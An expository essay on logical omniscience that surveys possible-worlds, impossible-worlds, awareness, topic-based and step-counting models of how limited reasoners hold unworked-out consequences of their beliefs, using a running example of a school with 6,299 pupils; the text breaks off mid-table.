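# How AI agents without logical omniscience represent consequences they have not yet derived

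## What it means to hold a belief and lack its consequences

An agent is logically omniscient if it knows all logical truths and everything that follows logically from what it knows, or if the same holds for its beliefs. No person or computer is logically omniscient, but every agent in the standard formal models of knowledge and belief is. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have therefore looked for models of agents that have not yet worked out everything that follows from their beliefs. Such a model has to specify what the agent believes before it derives these consequences, why some take more work to derive than others, and what the agent should do if it must act before it has finished.

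Kurt Konolige, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, illustrated the problem in the 1980s with an imaginary conversation in *Belief and Incompleteness*. Two computer programs are about to play chess. The first asks whether the second knows the rules, and it does. The first says that the second must then also know whether White has a forced win from the opening position. The second thinks this over and agrees, and they conclude that there is no reason to play.

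Most of this reasoning is sound. Chess is a finite game, so the rules do settle whether White can force a win, and anyone who could follow every line of play to its end would find out. But Konolige's programs could never search the whole tree of possible games, and neither could the fastest computers he could foresee. Their mistake is to assume that an agent knows all the consequences of what it believes. Because one program assumes this about its opponent and the other assumes it about itself, they call off a game they could have played.

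### The possible-worlds model

The assumption comes from a definition of knowledge that logicians have found very useful, given by the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). The definition uses possible worlds, which are complete and consistent ways things could be. All the truths of logic hold in every possible world. An agent knows that p if p is true in every possible world compatible with the agent's information.

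The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the definition with Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. The yard may contain only a hen, only a dog, both, or neither, which makes four possible worlds. The hen clucks all the time and the dog never barks. In this model, learning something means ruling out worlds, and the clucking rules out the two without a hen. Both remaining worlds contain a hen, so Zoe knows there is one. Only one of them contains a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog.

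The possible-worlds definition, on which an agent knows whatever is true in every world its information leaves open, is a good account of learning by looking and listening, but it doesn't explain learning by working something out. A tautology (a sentence true by its logical form alone, such as "there is a dog or there is no dog") is true in every possible world, so by this definition the agent already knows it. The length of the sentence makes no difference, so the agent also knows tautologies a million symbols long.

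Now suppose that Kp and K(p → q) both hold, where the arrow means "implies". Pick any world that the agent's information leaves open. Both p and p → q are true there. Possible worlds obey logic, so q is true there too. The argument did not depend on which world we picked, so q is true in all of them, and that is just what Kq means. Hence

(Kp and K(p → q)) → Kq

holds for every agent in every such model. Logicians call it axiom K.

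If q follows logically from p, then p → q is a logical truth, so the agent knows it. By axiom K, if the agent also knows p, it knows q. This holds for any number of premises, so the two results together give the agent's knowledge *closure* under logical consequence. Closure is the general name for a rule that whoever knows certain things also knows certain things that follow from them. The same argument applies to belief, using the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs instead of those compatible with its information.

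The result is hard to accept as a description of anybody. Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis about the distribution of the prime numbers in 1859. The proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI, and Euronews reported it in *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026). The possible-worlds model implies that anyone who knew the axioms of mathematics during those 167 years already knew the hypothesis was true.

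Closure comes in stronger and weaker forms, and some are easier to accept than others. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven. One says that whoever knows "p and q" knows p, which few people would dispute. Another says that whoever knows p knows "p or q", even if q is full of words the agent has never met. The strongest is closure under entailment, which in Jago's account implies all the others. The collapse argument challenges attempts to keep the weaker forms and drop the strongest. If an agent believes every easy consequence of its beliefs, a series of easy steps leads it to believe all their consequences.

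### The model as an ideal

Hintikka recognized the difficulty in 1962, writing that people can miss the fact that one statement follows from another, especially when both are complicated. He kept the logic but reinterpreted it. Someone who knows the premises and says that he does not know whether q, although q follows from them, need not be inconsistent. But if he were shown the argument in steps that he accepts, it would be irrational of him to keep saying that he does not know. Hintikka called such a position indefensible. Under this interpretation, the laws of his logic describe what a person can defend, which may differ from what the person has in mind.

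Roderick Chisholm replied that this was an odd use of "indefensible", since "She knows the axioms and does not know the theorem" may be true, and a true report is not indefensible. Jago finds a deeper fault in the phrase about an argument that the agent would accept. Nearly everyone accepts, with little argument, that nothing is red all over and green all over at once, but that is not a truth of logic, and Hintikka's system does not count people as knowing it. Conversely, some logical consequences are too long for anyone to read, and others depend on forms of proof that certain logicians reject. The definition could instead require only that a proof of q *exists*, but the defence would then assume the claim it was meant to support, that the agent counts as knowing q because q is provable from what it knows.

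A more modest defence takes the model to describe an ideal reasoner, or what is *implicit* in an ordinary reasoner's information, rather than what an ordinary reasoner knows. Computer scientists have often read the model this way, and Jago grants that the idealisation is harmless for some applications. An engineer who wants to know which facts follow from a machine's inputs can deduce them herself, so it doesn't matter to her whether the machine could.

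Logical omniscience is a poor model of an agent that must compute before it acts. It predicts the agent's behavior badly, as Konolige's programs show, and it is also a poor guide to what the agent should do. In the model, thinking rules out no possible worlds, because whatever the agent could find by thinking is already true in every world it still considers possible. Thinking therefore has no value, and an agent that took the model as a description of itself would never stop to think. A real chess player has to decide whether to spend another two minutes on the position, and a theory in which the player already knows the best move can't help with that decision.

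### Three reasons for missing a consequence

An agent may lack a concept. In *Logical omniscience*, a 2026 blog post, Schwarz gives the example of a speaker who says he doesn't know whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces because he doesn't know what "dodecahedron" means. It is a necessary truth that a dodecahedron has twelve faces, but the speaker is missing a fact about a word. A formal treatment called awareness logic suits cases like this one. It keeps the possible-worlds definition for implicit knowledge and adds a list of sentences the agent is aware of. The agent explicitly knows only the sentences on this list that it also knows implicitly.

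Robert Stalnaker, who defends the possible-worlds account of belief, extends the point about words to all of mathematics. He holds that people who seem ignorant of a mathematical truth are really ignorant of whether a certain sentence expresses a truth. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, accepts this but shows that it is not enough. In her example, Ola knows of each axiom sentence that it expresses a truth, and knows that the rules of inference lead from such sentences only to others like them. These facts entail that every theorem sentence also expresses a truth, so by closure Ola knows that too. The model therefore still cannot represent her as ignorant of whether a theorem sentence expresses a truth.

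An agent may have all the concepts needed to understand a consequence but lack the inference rule needed to derive it. Suppose a program has stored "p or q", "p implies r" and "q implies r", and its only rule is to infer B from A and "A implies B". Proof by cases would yield r, but the program lacks that rule and has neither p nor q by itself, so it can never derive r. A logician who rejects a classical form of proof is in a similar position by choice.

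An agent may also have the concepts and the rules but lack the time or memory to derive a consequence, as chess programs do. This kind of gap is the hardest to hide in a possible-worlds model. More time would help a chess player, who already has everything else, but it would not help the man with the dodecahedron or the program that cannot argue by cases.

In practice these reasons overlap. A good rule saves time. Anyone who knows that a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is can replace a long division with a short addition. Schwarz explained the reason for this rule to his ten-year-old daughter and reports that he told her nothing she didn't already know. She knew that "ab" stands for ten times a plus b, that ten times a is nine times a plus a, and that nine times a is divisible by 3, but she had not put these facts together. An agent that is short of time may also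 consider only some of its beliefs and leave out the one it needed.

The right remedy depends on why the agent lacks the consequence. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) compares four: listing the agent's beliefs sentence by sentence, awareness, algorithms that compute what the agent knows, and worlds in which logic fails. One can make awareness cover the chess programs by counting them as unaware of whatever they have not computed, but this strains the word, since they are aware of the question whether White can force a win and just can't answer it.

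### Information that is available and information in use

An agent may believe a consequence of its beliefs without ever having derived it. Most people have never considered whether 1,000,002 is even, but it would be strange to say they don't know, since they would answer at once if asked.

Stalnaker distinguishes information that is *available* to guide an agent's actions from information that the agent has actually used. In his view, knowledge is a capacity to make one's actions depend on one's information, and an agent can have a capacity without using it. He counts information as available if it can "easily be used to determine an output". Soysal follows him here. Someone with a quick and reliable method for multiplying can know what 197 times 49 is before working it out. But if she would need months of work to find out that 38,629 is prime, she does not yet know it, even though it follows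 from arithmetic she learned at school.

Nearly everything now depends on what "easily" means. Soysal defines it in terms of an algorithm that runs within a resource limit, which can vary with the situation. Schwarz doesn't define it but describes what a definition would have to explain. In his example, he makes a chess move that lets his opponent mate him in two, even though he had every fact he needed to foresee it: where the bishop could go, which replies he would have, and how each of them loses. His problem, he says, is "one of access, not ignorance". Access here means being able to make a given behaviour depend on given information under given conditions. It comes in degrees, since a player who can combine two or three facts may fail with seven or eight.

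### The school with 6,299 pupils

In Soysal's example, Ola does not know that 5,801 is prime. As a variant, suppose an agent has stored that a school has 6,299 pupils. Someone planning a sports day asks whether the pupils can be split into two or more equal teams of at least two pupils each, and wants the answer at once.

They cannot, because 6,299 is prime. The straightforward way to find this out is trial division. If 6,299 were the product of two smaller whole numbers, one of them would be no larger than the square root of 6,299, which is a little over 79, so some prime up to 79 would divide 6,299. The agent has to divide by each of the 22 primes from 2 to 79 and find a remainder every time.

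Other consequences of the same stored fact take much less computation to derive. The last digit shows that the school can't be split into two equal halves. It can't be split into three equal teams either, because the digits add up to 26, which is not a multiple of 3. The agent can give both answers as soon as it is asked, even if it has never thought about either. To answer the general question about teams, it would have to do 22 divisions, and it doesn't have time, although it already has all the concepts and information about the school that it needs.

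The example also shows that the agent's ignorance isn't only about language. One might say that the agent is only unsure what some sentence expresses, because it is a necessary truth that 6,299 is prime. But the agent also doesn't know that the school's pupils cannot be split into equal teams, which is an ordinary fact about the school that one new pupil would change. It might show this without using language, by sending everyone out to the field and starting to count off teams.

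Suppose the planner now allows five seconds, at one division a second. The agent tries 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, finds a remainder each time, and has to answer. It is surely better placed to answer than before, because it has ruled out many ways of forming equal teams. But in the possible-worlds model, the same worlds are open after five seconds as at the start. None of them contains equal teams, so the agent already knew the answer before it did any division.

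## Models that add impossible worlds

A model can represent what the agent gains from its five divisions by adding worlds in which the pupils do form equal teams. These worlds are arithmetically impossible, but the agent can't tell this until it has finished dividing.

Hintikka (1975), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, made this change to his own theory. As Jago reconstructs the argument, Hintikka began with four assumptions that cannot all be true:

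1. An agent knows that p exactly when p is true in every world its information leaves open.
2. Some agents know a thing without knowing everything that follows from it.
3. A sentence is a logical truth exactly when it is true in every possible world.
4. Every world that an agent's information leaves open is a possible world.

Hintikka took it to be plainly true that people can know something without knowing everything that logically follows from it. He rejected the assumption, which he thought people usually make without noticing, that every world that is possible as far as someone knows is also logically possible. Nobody keeps deriving consequences from what they know forever, so people have to consider options "which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions".

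He turned to the urn models of the logician Veikko Rantala for an exact account of such worlds. These treat a sentence containing "every" or "some" as a game in which two players draw individuals from an urn. The urn's contents may change between draws, whereas in an ordinary world they stay the same. For example, the urn might hold two individuals, a and b, for the first two draws but only a for the third. "For every x, there is something other than x" needs two draws and is true in this world. "For every x and every y, there is something other than x" is logically equivalent but needs three draws, and it is false, because if x is a, the third draw can't produce anything else. An agent that thinks only two draws ahead would find nothing wrong with this world.

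In urn models, some inconsistencies are therefore harder to see than others because detecting them takes more draws. But the urn affects only "every" and "some". "And", "or" and "not" behave as usual, so the agent still believes everything that follows from its beliefs by the logic of those words, however long the derivation.

### The school with impossible worlds

Rantala later proposed a more permissive semantics, which Halpern and Pucella set out in a simple form. A model contains both possible worlds, in which sentences are true or false in the usual way, and impossible worlds. Each impossible world has its own list of sentences, and a sentence is true there if and only if it is on the list. The agent knows a sentence if it is true in every world accessible to the agent, whether possible or impossible, and belief is defined the same way. Logical truth still depends only on the possible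 worlds, so adding impossible worlds can change what the agent knows but not which sentences are logically true.

Halpern and Pucella apply the impossible-worlds approach to Alice, who does not know whether some number is prime. The approach needs only two worlds, one where the number is prime and one where it is not, and Alice considers both possible.

| Sentence | World 1 (possible, and actual) | World 2 (impossible) |
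|---|---|---|
| The school has 6,299 pupils | true | true |
| 6,299 is odd | true | true |
| 6,299 is prime | true | not true |
| The pupils can form equal teams | not true | true |

The agent knows how many pupils there are and that the number is odd. It does not know that 6,299 is prime, because it has not ruled out World 2, and it does not believe that the pupils can form equal teams, because it has not ruled out World 1 either. If we add "the agent does not know that 6,299 is prime" to World 2's list, the agent also knows this about itself, since the sentence is true in both worlds.

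To show what five divisions achieve, we can replace World 2 with 22 impossible worlds, one for each prime from 2 to 79. Each world's list includes the sentence that its prime is the smallest one to divide 6,299. Each division rules out one of these worlds, as looking and listening ruled out worlds for Zoe. Dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 leaves 17 of them. After all 22 divisions, only the actual world remains, and the agent knows that 6,299 is prime.

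Halpern and Pucella suggest a general recipe for building such models. The modeller admits every world that fits some loose description and then applies a test that removes the clearly impossible ones. A test with few resources might establish that 3 is prime but could not do the same for 2^24,036,583 − 1, which has more than seven million digits. A test with more resources removes more worlds. The recipe deliberately does not specify how multiplication works in the worlds it admits. If it did, it would be hard to see how an agent who understands multiplication could imagine two smaller numbers whose product is the prime 6,299.

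### Worlds where anything goes and worlds with a weaker logic

Rantala's semantics doesn't require "6,299 is odd" to be on World 2's list. We put it there because an agent that knows the number would surely know this as well. If we remove it, the model still satisfies the rules, but the agent no longer knows that 6,299 is odd.

Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, use the philosopher Francesco Berto's labels for two views of what counts as an impossible world. On the "American" stance, any set of sentences makes a world, while on the "Australasian" stance, impossible worlds must obey some logic weaker than classical logic.

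American worlds avoid logical omniscience easily, since for any two sentences there is a world that contains the first and lacks the second. But they also allow agents who are totally incompetent at logic. Bjerring and Skipper imagine someone leaving the house who believes that it is snowing heavily and that if it is snowing heavily she should wear a winter jacket. We expect her to put the jacket on, but the American model gives us no reason to, because it allows her to hold both beliefs without believing that she should wear it. In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, Bjerring raises another problem for anyone who hoped that worlds would explain what sentences mean. If the content of a sentence is the set of worlds where it is true, then no two sentences have the same content, and the worlds add nothing to the sentences themselves.

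Australasian worlds have more structure. The weaker logic they obey could be intuitionistic, which does not accept "p or not p" as a general law, or paraconsistent, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. The agent then escapes some classical consequences of its beliefs, but it still believes every consequence that the weaker logic allows, however long the derivation. This does not help in the school example, because an intuitionist accepts each of the 22 divisions and also the conclusion. An agent that believed the axioms of arithmetic and all their intuitionistic consequences would therefore know that 6,299 is prime without dividing anything. Bjerring and Skipper make a similar point about a program that generates proofs with entirely classical rules and misses consequences only because it runs out of time.

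Jago (2013) argues in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge* that paraconsistent worlds have a further fault. When such a world breaks classical logic, it does so obviously, because some sentence is both true and false. A mathematician who wonders whether a theorem holds considers an impossible situation, since one of the two answers is impossible, but she doesn't seriously consider obvious impossibilities, such as a number being its own successor.

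These models seem to need worlds that are impossible, but not obviously so. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in a letter that he could reason about "subtly impossible situations" but did not understand how to tell them from the blatant ones. Bjerring looked for a dividing line between the two and proved that none exists for one important kind of world.

He calls a world blatantly impossible if a contradiction (some A together with not-A) follows from its sentences in at most one step. He shows that every *maximal* impossible world is blatantly impossible, where a maximal world contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. Suppose a maximal world never contains both A and not-A, and contains "if A then B" exactly when it lacks A or contains B. Then some assignment of truth values makes all its sentences true, so the world is possible. An impossible maximal world must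 therefore break one of these two rules. It may contain both A and not-A. It may contain A, "if A then B" and not-B, in which case one step yields B, which contradicts not-B. Or it may contain the negation of "if A then B" along with not-A or B. That negation implies both A and not-B, so one step again yields a contradiction.

The proof covers only propositional logic, but the school example gives an informal reason to expect such a result. A maximal world in which the pupils form equal teams must specify the number of teams, the number of pupils in each, and every line of the multiplication. At least one of those lines will contain an elementary mistake.

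To avoid this problem, Bjerring allows partial worlds, which leave some questions open. A world might contain just A, B, "if A then (if B then C)" and not-C. This world is only subtly impossible, because reaching the contradiction takes two steps. But it stays that way only by leaving out "if B then C", which follows from its sentences in one step. Adding that sentence would put the contradiction one step away.

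### The collapse argument

This problem does not depend on worlds. An agent with *logical competence* can draw at least the easy consequences of what it believes. Bjerring and Skipper count a consequence as easy if the agent can reach it by applying rules from a given set of inference rules at most n times, where n can be larger for a trained logician than for a first-year student. One could try to capture competence by requiring the agent to believe every easy consequence of its beliefs. Suppose it does, and that some remote conclusion q follows from things it believes.

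1. Write out a proof of q as a series of lines q₁, q₂ and so on, where each line follows from the agent's beliefs and the earlier lines by one use of a rule.
2. The first line, q₁, is one step from what the agent believes. The agent believes every easy consequence of its beliefs, so it believes q₁.
3. The second line is one step from the original beliefs together with q₁. The agent believes all of these, so it believes q₂.
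4. The same reasoning applies to each later line, and the last line is q.

The agent therefore believes q, even if the proof is a million lines long. If its rules are complete for classical logic, it believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. Setting n at 1 does not help, because n only limits how far a consequence can be from the agent's current beliefs, and each new belief becomes a starting point for the next step. The steps also take no time, since the requirement describes what the agent believes at a single moment.

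The argument assumes that long proofs break down into easy steps, which is hard to deny for rules such as inferring B from A and "if A then B". The result is weaker if the agent's rules are limited. For example, an agent whose only rule is to infer not-p from "if p then q" and not-q will draw that conclusion from those two beliefs and then stop, whatever the value of n. Another way to avoid the result is to say that the agent keeps its premises in separate compartments of its mind. Jago answers that someone who has written all her premises on one page has certainly put them together, but still misses most of what follows from them.

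So every agent that does not believe everything its rules can prove lacks some easy consequence of its beliefs. The agent in the school could do any one of the 22 divisions and combine any two results. If it believed the outcome of every such step, it would already believe that 6,299 is prime.

### Can anyone say which easy consequence is missing?

Jago accepts this conclusion. He calls an easy consequence that an agent fails to know an *epistemic oversight*, and grants that everybody has some. But he points out that we seem unable to name one without calling the agent irrational. For example, if a woman knows that it is windy and snowing, it would be very strange to say she doesn't know that it is snowing.

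Jago treats oversights like borderline cases of a vague word. A party guest who takes 1,000 sweets is greedy and one who takes 3 is not, but nobody can say at which sweet greed begins. In the same way, if a long proof leads from what an agent knows to something she does not know, her knowledge ends at some line of the proof, but it is never determinate which. Jago holds that we should assert only what is determinate, so we can say that the agent has oversights but are never entitled to point to one.

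Jago supports this with a formal model that ranks impossible worlds by the size of the shortest proof that they are impossible. Worlds with an explicit contradiction come lowest, and possible worlds, for which there is no such proof, come highest. Some worlds are then clearly open to the agent and others clearly are not, but there is no sharp boundary between them, just as there is none between men who are tall and men who are not. For any given cut-off, Jago counts a consequence as trivial if no world above the cut-off makes the premises true and the conclusion false. The step from "A and B" to A needs a cut-off of 2, and the step from A and "if A then B" to B needs a cut-off of 3. The model avoids the collapse because two trivial steps in a row can lead to a conclusion that is not trivial.

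A trivial consequence A can still be neither true nor false at some worlds above the cut-off, in which case the agent does not know A. But Jago also considers a slightly different boundary around the agent's open worlds, which excludes these impossible worlds. With that boundary, the agent knows A. A claim is determinate only if it holds for all acceptable boundaries, so it is not determinate that the agent fails to know A. Jago proves that an agent never determinately fails to know a trivial consequence of what it determinately knows.

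Bjerring and Skipper offer a counterexample. A simple artificial agent believes only p₁, "if p₁ then p₂", "if p₂ then p₃" and so on up to pₖ. Its one rule is to infer B from A and "if A then B", and it can apply this rule only once. The only easy consequence of its beliefs is p₂, so its oversight must be p₂, with no indeterminacy.

Jago might object to the words "and nothing else". He tests for belief by asking whether an attentive agent would sincerely assent, and this agent would assent to p₂ at once, so by his test it believes p₂. But p₃ is then one step from its beliefs, and the agent would not assent to p₃, because it can apply its rule only once. We can therefore identify the oversight whether or not we count p₂ as a belief. Jago's account is more convincing for people, whose limits are blurred, than for a machine that can take only a fixed number of steps.

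Bjerring and Skipper also doubt that indeterminacy explains what competent agents do. Suppose we ask an agent about each easy consequence of her beliefs in turn, and she says "yes" every time. Each answer is good evidence that she believes that consequence, yet we know she lacked at least one of these beliefs. Jago seems forced to say that some of our evidence lapses during the questioning, and he doesn't explain why. A simpler explanation is that each question prompts a quick inference, so the agent comes to believe the answer when asked. If so, a determinate oversight isn't irrational, and the comparison with vagueness is no longer needed. Bjerring and Skipper build their own model on this idea, keeping the American worlds and adding a way to express what an agent believes after a given number of steps.

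### How much the permissive model adds to a list

Halpern and Pucella compare impossible worlds with two list-based approaches. A *syntactic structure* attaches a list of sentences to each possible world, and the agent knows exactly the sentences on the list. In an *awareness structure*, the kind of model that awareness logic uses, the agent knows only the listed sentences that are also true in every world it considers possible.

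A theorem that Halpern and Pucella take from earlier work shows that all three approaches can represent the same states of knowledge. For any finite set of sentences and any consistent description of the facts, each approach has a model in which the description is true and the agent knows exactly those sentences. In a syntactic structure, the set is the list of sentences the agent knows. In an impossible-worlds structure, the agent considers only one world possible, and it is an impossible world in which exactly those sentences are true. In an awareness structure, the set is the list of sentences the agent is aware of, and the agent considers no worlds possible. Every sentence then counts as true in all the worlds the agent considers possible, because there are none, so the agent knows every sentence on the list and no others.

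In the middle case, the permissive model's one open world does nothing that the list would not do alone. Halpern and Pucella show that, without further restrictions, permissive models have no laws of knowledge beyond ordinary propositional logic. If a modeller thinks the agent in the school should know that 6,299 is odd, she has to add that knowledge by hand, and the model doesn't identify which other consequences of the number are equally easy to derive.

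The equivalence no longer holds if the agent must leave at least one *possible* world open. Everything it knows must then be true in that world, so it cannot know inconsistent things. This restriction affects impossible-worlds and awareness structures but not syntactic ones, where what the agent knows does not depend on which worlds are open. The agent in the school example meets the requirement, because World 1 is open. But suppose it makes a division error and concludes that the pupils can form equal teams, while still believing that there are 6,299 of them. No possible world fits both beliefs, so only impossible worlds can be open to it.

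The restriction also affects how the two approaches treat knowledge about knowledge. In an awareness structure, an agent may know that it knows p without knowing p, because its list can contain the sentence "I know p" but not p. Impossible-worlds structures rule this out when at least one possible world is open. If the agent knows that it knows p, then "the agent knows p" is true in that world, so p is true in every open world and the agent knows p.

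Awareness structures and models with impossible worlds differ much more once probabilities are added. A modeller gives the open worlds, of which there must be at least one, weights that add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the open worlds where it is true. In an awareness structure, the list limits what the agent knows but does not affect the probabilities. All the open worlds are possible, so "6,299 is prime" has probability 1 before the agent has done any division.

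Impossible worlds can represent an agent that is unsure. About 11.4 per cent of the whole numbers near 6,299 are prime, so the agent in the school might start by giving a weight of 0.114 to the actual world, where 6,299 is prime. It could divide the rest according to how often each prime is the smallest factor of a number, giving one half to the world where 2 divides 6,299, one sixth to the world where 3 is the smallest factor, and so on. The first five divisions remove worlds that carry about 79 per cent of the weight. If the agent scales the remaining weights so that they sum to 1, its probability that 6,299 is prime rises to about 55 per cent. This is a natural way to describe what the agent gained in five seconds, which no awareness structure can do.

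But the model gives no reason to prefer these numbers to any others. Halpern and Pucella show that the probabilities of sentences only have to lie between 0 and 1, and that anything the agent knows must have a probability above 0. The probabilities of p and not-p can add up to more than 1 if an open world with some weight contains both, and to less than 1 if it contains neither. So the freedom that lets the agent be unsure about primes also lets it assign incoherent probabilities to claims about the weather. Soysal also uses impossible worlds, but constrains them, as part of an account that ties belief to what an agent can compute in time.

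### Models of missing concepts

Halpern and Pucella still recommend awareness structures for agents that lack a concept, such as someone who cannot contemplate some possible outcomes of a war. Several recent logics develop this idea without impossible worlds.

Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, split the content of a sentence into the possible worlds where it is true and its topic (what it is about). An agent knows a sentence if the sentence is true in every world the agent's knowledge leaves open and its topic is part of the topic of that knowledge. In an example they borrow from Stalnaker, William III, the seventeenth-century king of England, might have known that England could avoid war with France. It follows that England could avoid nuclear war with France, but he did not know the second claim because he could not think about nuclear war.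 On the same theory, anyone who knows that Jones is horrendously late also knows that Jones is late, because the second content is part of the first.

This gives a principled answer to which consequences an agent knows automatically, which the permissive model could not do. But Hawke and his co-authors expressly set computation aside. In their example, someone knows that 113 guests came to a ball without knowing that the number of guests is prime. They grant that this person may fully understand what a prime is. To allow for such cases, they also split an agent's knowledge into separate frames of mind, so that the number of guests can be in one frame and the topic of primes in another. If one frame has both, their definition implies that the agent knows the number is prime, because it is prime in every possible world where 113 guests came. The model therefore can't represent the agent in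 the school, which has the number and the concept together but hasn't done the division yet.

In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) use topics to define ignorance. An agent is ignorant whether p if it does not grasp the topic of p, or if p is true in some of its open worlds and false in others. An agent that grasps the topic of primes is never ignorant whether 6,299 is prime, because "6,299 is prime" has the same truth value in all its open worlds.

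Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, repair a different weakness, this one in awareness logic. In their example, two students in a geometry exam must say whether an angle is 30 degrees, and one is unaware of a theorem about exterior angles that the proof requires. Under the usual definition, she still counts as knowing the answer, because it follows from what she implicitly knows and she is aware of the question. Kubono and Tojo change the definition so that she can't tell apart two worlds that differ only in matters she is unaware of. A chain of such worlds then connects the actual world to one where the angle is not 30 degrees, so she no longer counts as knowing. They do not apply their logic to a chess player who knows the rules but overlooks a checkmate, because such a player may be aware of everything relevant and still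 face too many lines of play to search.

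## Models that count the steps of reasoning

Two chess players may start from the same position and rules, but the one who has already followed three lines of play will believe things the other does not. A model can represent this by recording how far each player has reasoned. In the 1980s, Drapkin and Perlis proposed in *Step-Logics* to study everyday reasoning this way, by looking at an agent's steps at a given time instead of all the conclusions it ever reaches.

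*Reasoning Situated in Time I* (Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis 1990) uses the term "final tray" for the set of all conclusions an agent would ever reach. Most logics of belief describe only this set and ignore when the agent reaches each conclusion. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis extend this criticism even to Konolige's work, because he limited his agents' rules of inference but still credited the agents with everything those rules could ever prove.

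### Reasoning while the clock ticks

In step logic, an agent has no beliefs at step 0. At each later step, it takes in any new observations and draws every conclusion it can reach by applying a rule once to its beliefs at the previous step. If it believes at step 5 that it is raining and that the streets are wet if it is raining, then it believes at step 6 that the streets are wet. It can't draw conclusions from the wet streets until step 7. The agent has finitely many beliefs at each step, so we can list them all. The collapse argument doesn't apply, because the agent derives each line of a proof one step after the line before it.

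The agent also has beliefs about the time, so at step 6 it believes "it is now step 6", and at step 7 it drops this belief. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis wanted a logic that could eventually handle a case in which Dudley must save Nell from an oncoming train, and every second he spends planning leaves him one second less to act. *Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem* applies the logic to an old puzzle in which each wise man must work out the colour of the spot on his own forehead. He can do so only by considering how much time the others have had to think without answering.

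Time also matters when an agent reasons from its own ignorance. Suppose a man believes that if he had a brother, he would know it. At step 1 he has no belief that he has a brother. At step 2 he concludes that he didn't know of one at step 1, and at step 3 he concludes that he has none. He can't record his ignorance at step 1, because adding a belief would change the set of beliefs he was checking. There are also infinitely many things he doesn't know, so he only records his ignorance of sentences that occur somewhere within his beliefs.

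If the agent then learns that he does have a brother, he holds two contradictory beliefs. He notices the contradiction one step later, and at the step after that he stops carrying either belief forward, although he may derive one of them again from something else. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the final set of conclusions would contain every sentence. The step-logic agent has a chance to resolve the contradiction before that happens.

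Drawing every available conclusion takes a lot of computation. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis programmed a very simple agent that deduced only tautologies, and after a few steps it had deduced so many that their IBM PC-AT struggled to compute the next ones.

### Belief after some number of steps

Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues developed the approach further in *Active Logics*. Bjerring and Skipper took from this work the idea that one step of reasoning is one application of a rule. In their model, the agent draws conclusions gradually and can follow different lines of reasoning. The model describes where each would lead.

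Let R be the agent's set of inference rules and n, as before, the number of steps it can easily take. The formula Bp means that the agent believes p, and ⟨n⟩Bp means that at least one way of taking up to n steps of reasoning leads it to believe p.

Belief still means truth in every world open to the agent, and the impossible worlds are the permissive kind, which can have any list of sentences. Reasoning adds sentences to these lists. The *n-radius* of an impossible world is the set of impossible worlds whose lists keep everything on the original list and add only what follows from it within n uses of the rules in R. Suppose a world's list contains only "if p then q" and not-q. Its 1-radius includes the world itself, since the agent may do nothing, and a world that adds not-p, if R has the rule for inferring it. A possible world already contains all its consequences, so its n-radius contains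 only itself.

When the agent reasons, it replaces each open world with one member of that world's n-radius. ⟨n⟩Bp is true if the replacements can be chosen so that every one of them contains p.

The woman about to go out into the snow might have two impossible worlds open to her, because she doesn't know whether the buses are running. The lists for both worlds contain "it is snowing heavily" and "if it is snowing heavily, I should wear a winter jacket", but neither contains "I should wear a winter jacket", so she doesn't yet believe that she should wear one. One step of reasoning adds that sentence to both lists, and she then believes it. If only one list had included the snow, she could have extended only that one, and she would have had to look out of the window to find out whether it was snowing.

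Bjerring and Skipper's main theorem says how these numbers combine. Suppose that q follows from p₁, …, pₖ within n uses of the rules. Then

⟨m₁⟩Bp₁, …, ⟨mₖ⟩Bpₖ together imply ⟨m₁ + … + mₖ + n⟩Bq.

In one example, an agent believes p after 1 step of reasoning and "if p then q" after 2 steps. It takes the step to p first. Reasoning only adds sentences, and the theorem assumes that extra premises never block an inference, so the agent can still take the two steps to "if p then q". Both premises are then in every open world, and one more step yields q. The agent therefore believes q after at most 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps. It may need fewer, since the derivations of the two premises may share a step.

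The theorem also applies to the example of the school with 6,299 pupils if R contains a rule for doing one division and a rule for combining the results. Computing each of the 22 remainders takes one step and combining them takes another, so the agent believes that 6,299 is prime after 23 steps. If it can take only five steps, it cannot reach this conclusion.

When the agent already believes all the premises, the m's are zero and the theorem gives ⟨n⟩Bq for every q that follows within n steps. The agent therefore remains logically competent, since if it believes the premises of an easy inference, it can always come to believe the conclusion and act on it. Axiom K would have made the conclusion a belief from the start, which the collapse argument requires. In the dynamic model, the agent believes the first line of a proof after one step, the second after two and the millionth after a million.

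But the agent never uses up its n steps. Once it has derived the first line of a proof, it is in a new belief state, from which it can again take n steps. A questioner could therefore lead it through a proof of any length, one line at a time.

### Rules with different costs

In *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking* (2019), Solaki, Berto and Smets give the agent limited resources, such as time and memory. Each inference uses up some of these resources, and the amounts can differ between rules because people find some single steps harder than others. In experiments, people do better at inferring q from p and "if p then q" (modus ponens) than at inferring not-p from not-q and "if p then q" (modus tollens).

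In one example, Jill believes that the odds of surviving the first month after an operation are 90 per cent. She has concluded that the operation is safe, but not that 10 per cent of patients die within the month. She starts with 15 units of time and 9 of memory, and each use of modus ponens takes 3 units of time and 2 of memory. Using the rule once lets her derive the 10 per cent death rate and leaves her with 12 units of time and 7 of memory. She could also use the same amount to derive again that the operation is safe, but she would learn nothing new.

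Another example shows an agent running out. It knows not-not-p and "if p then q", and it is trying to reach "p and q".

| Inference | Cost in time and memory | Time and memory left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 5 and 10 | |
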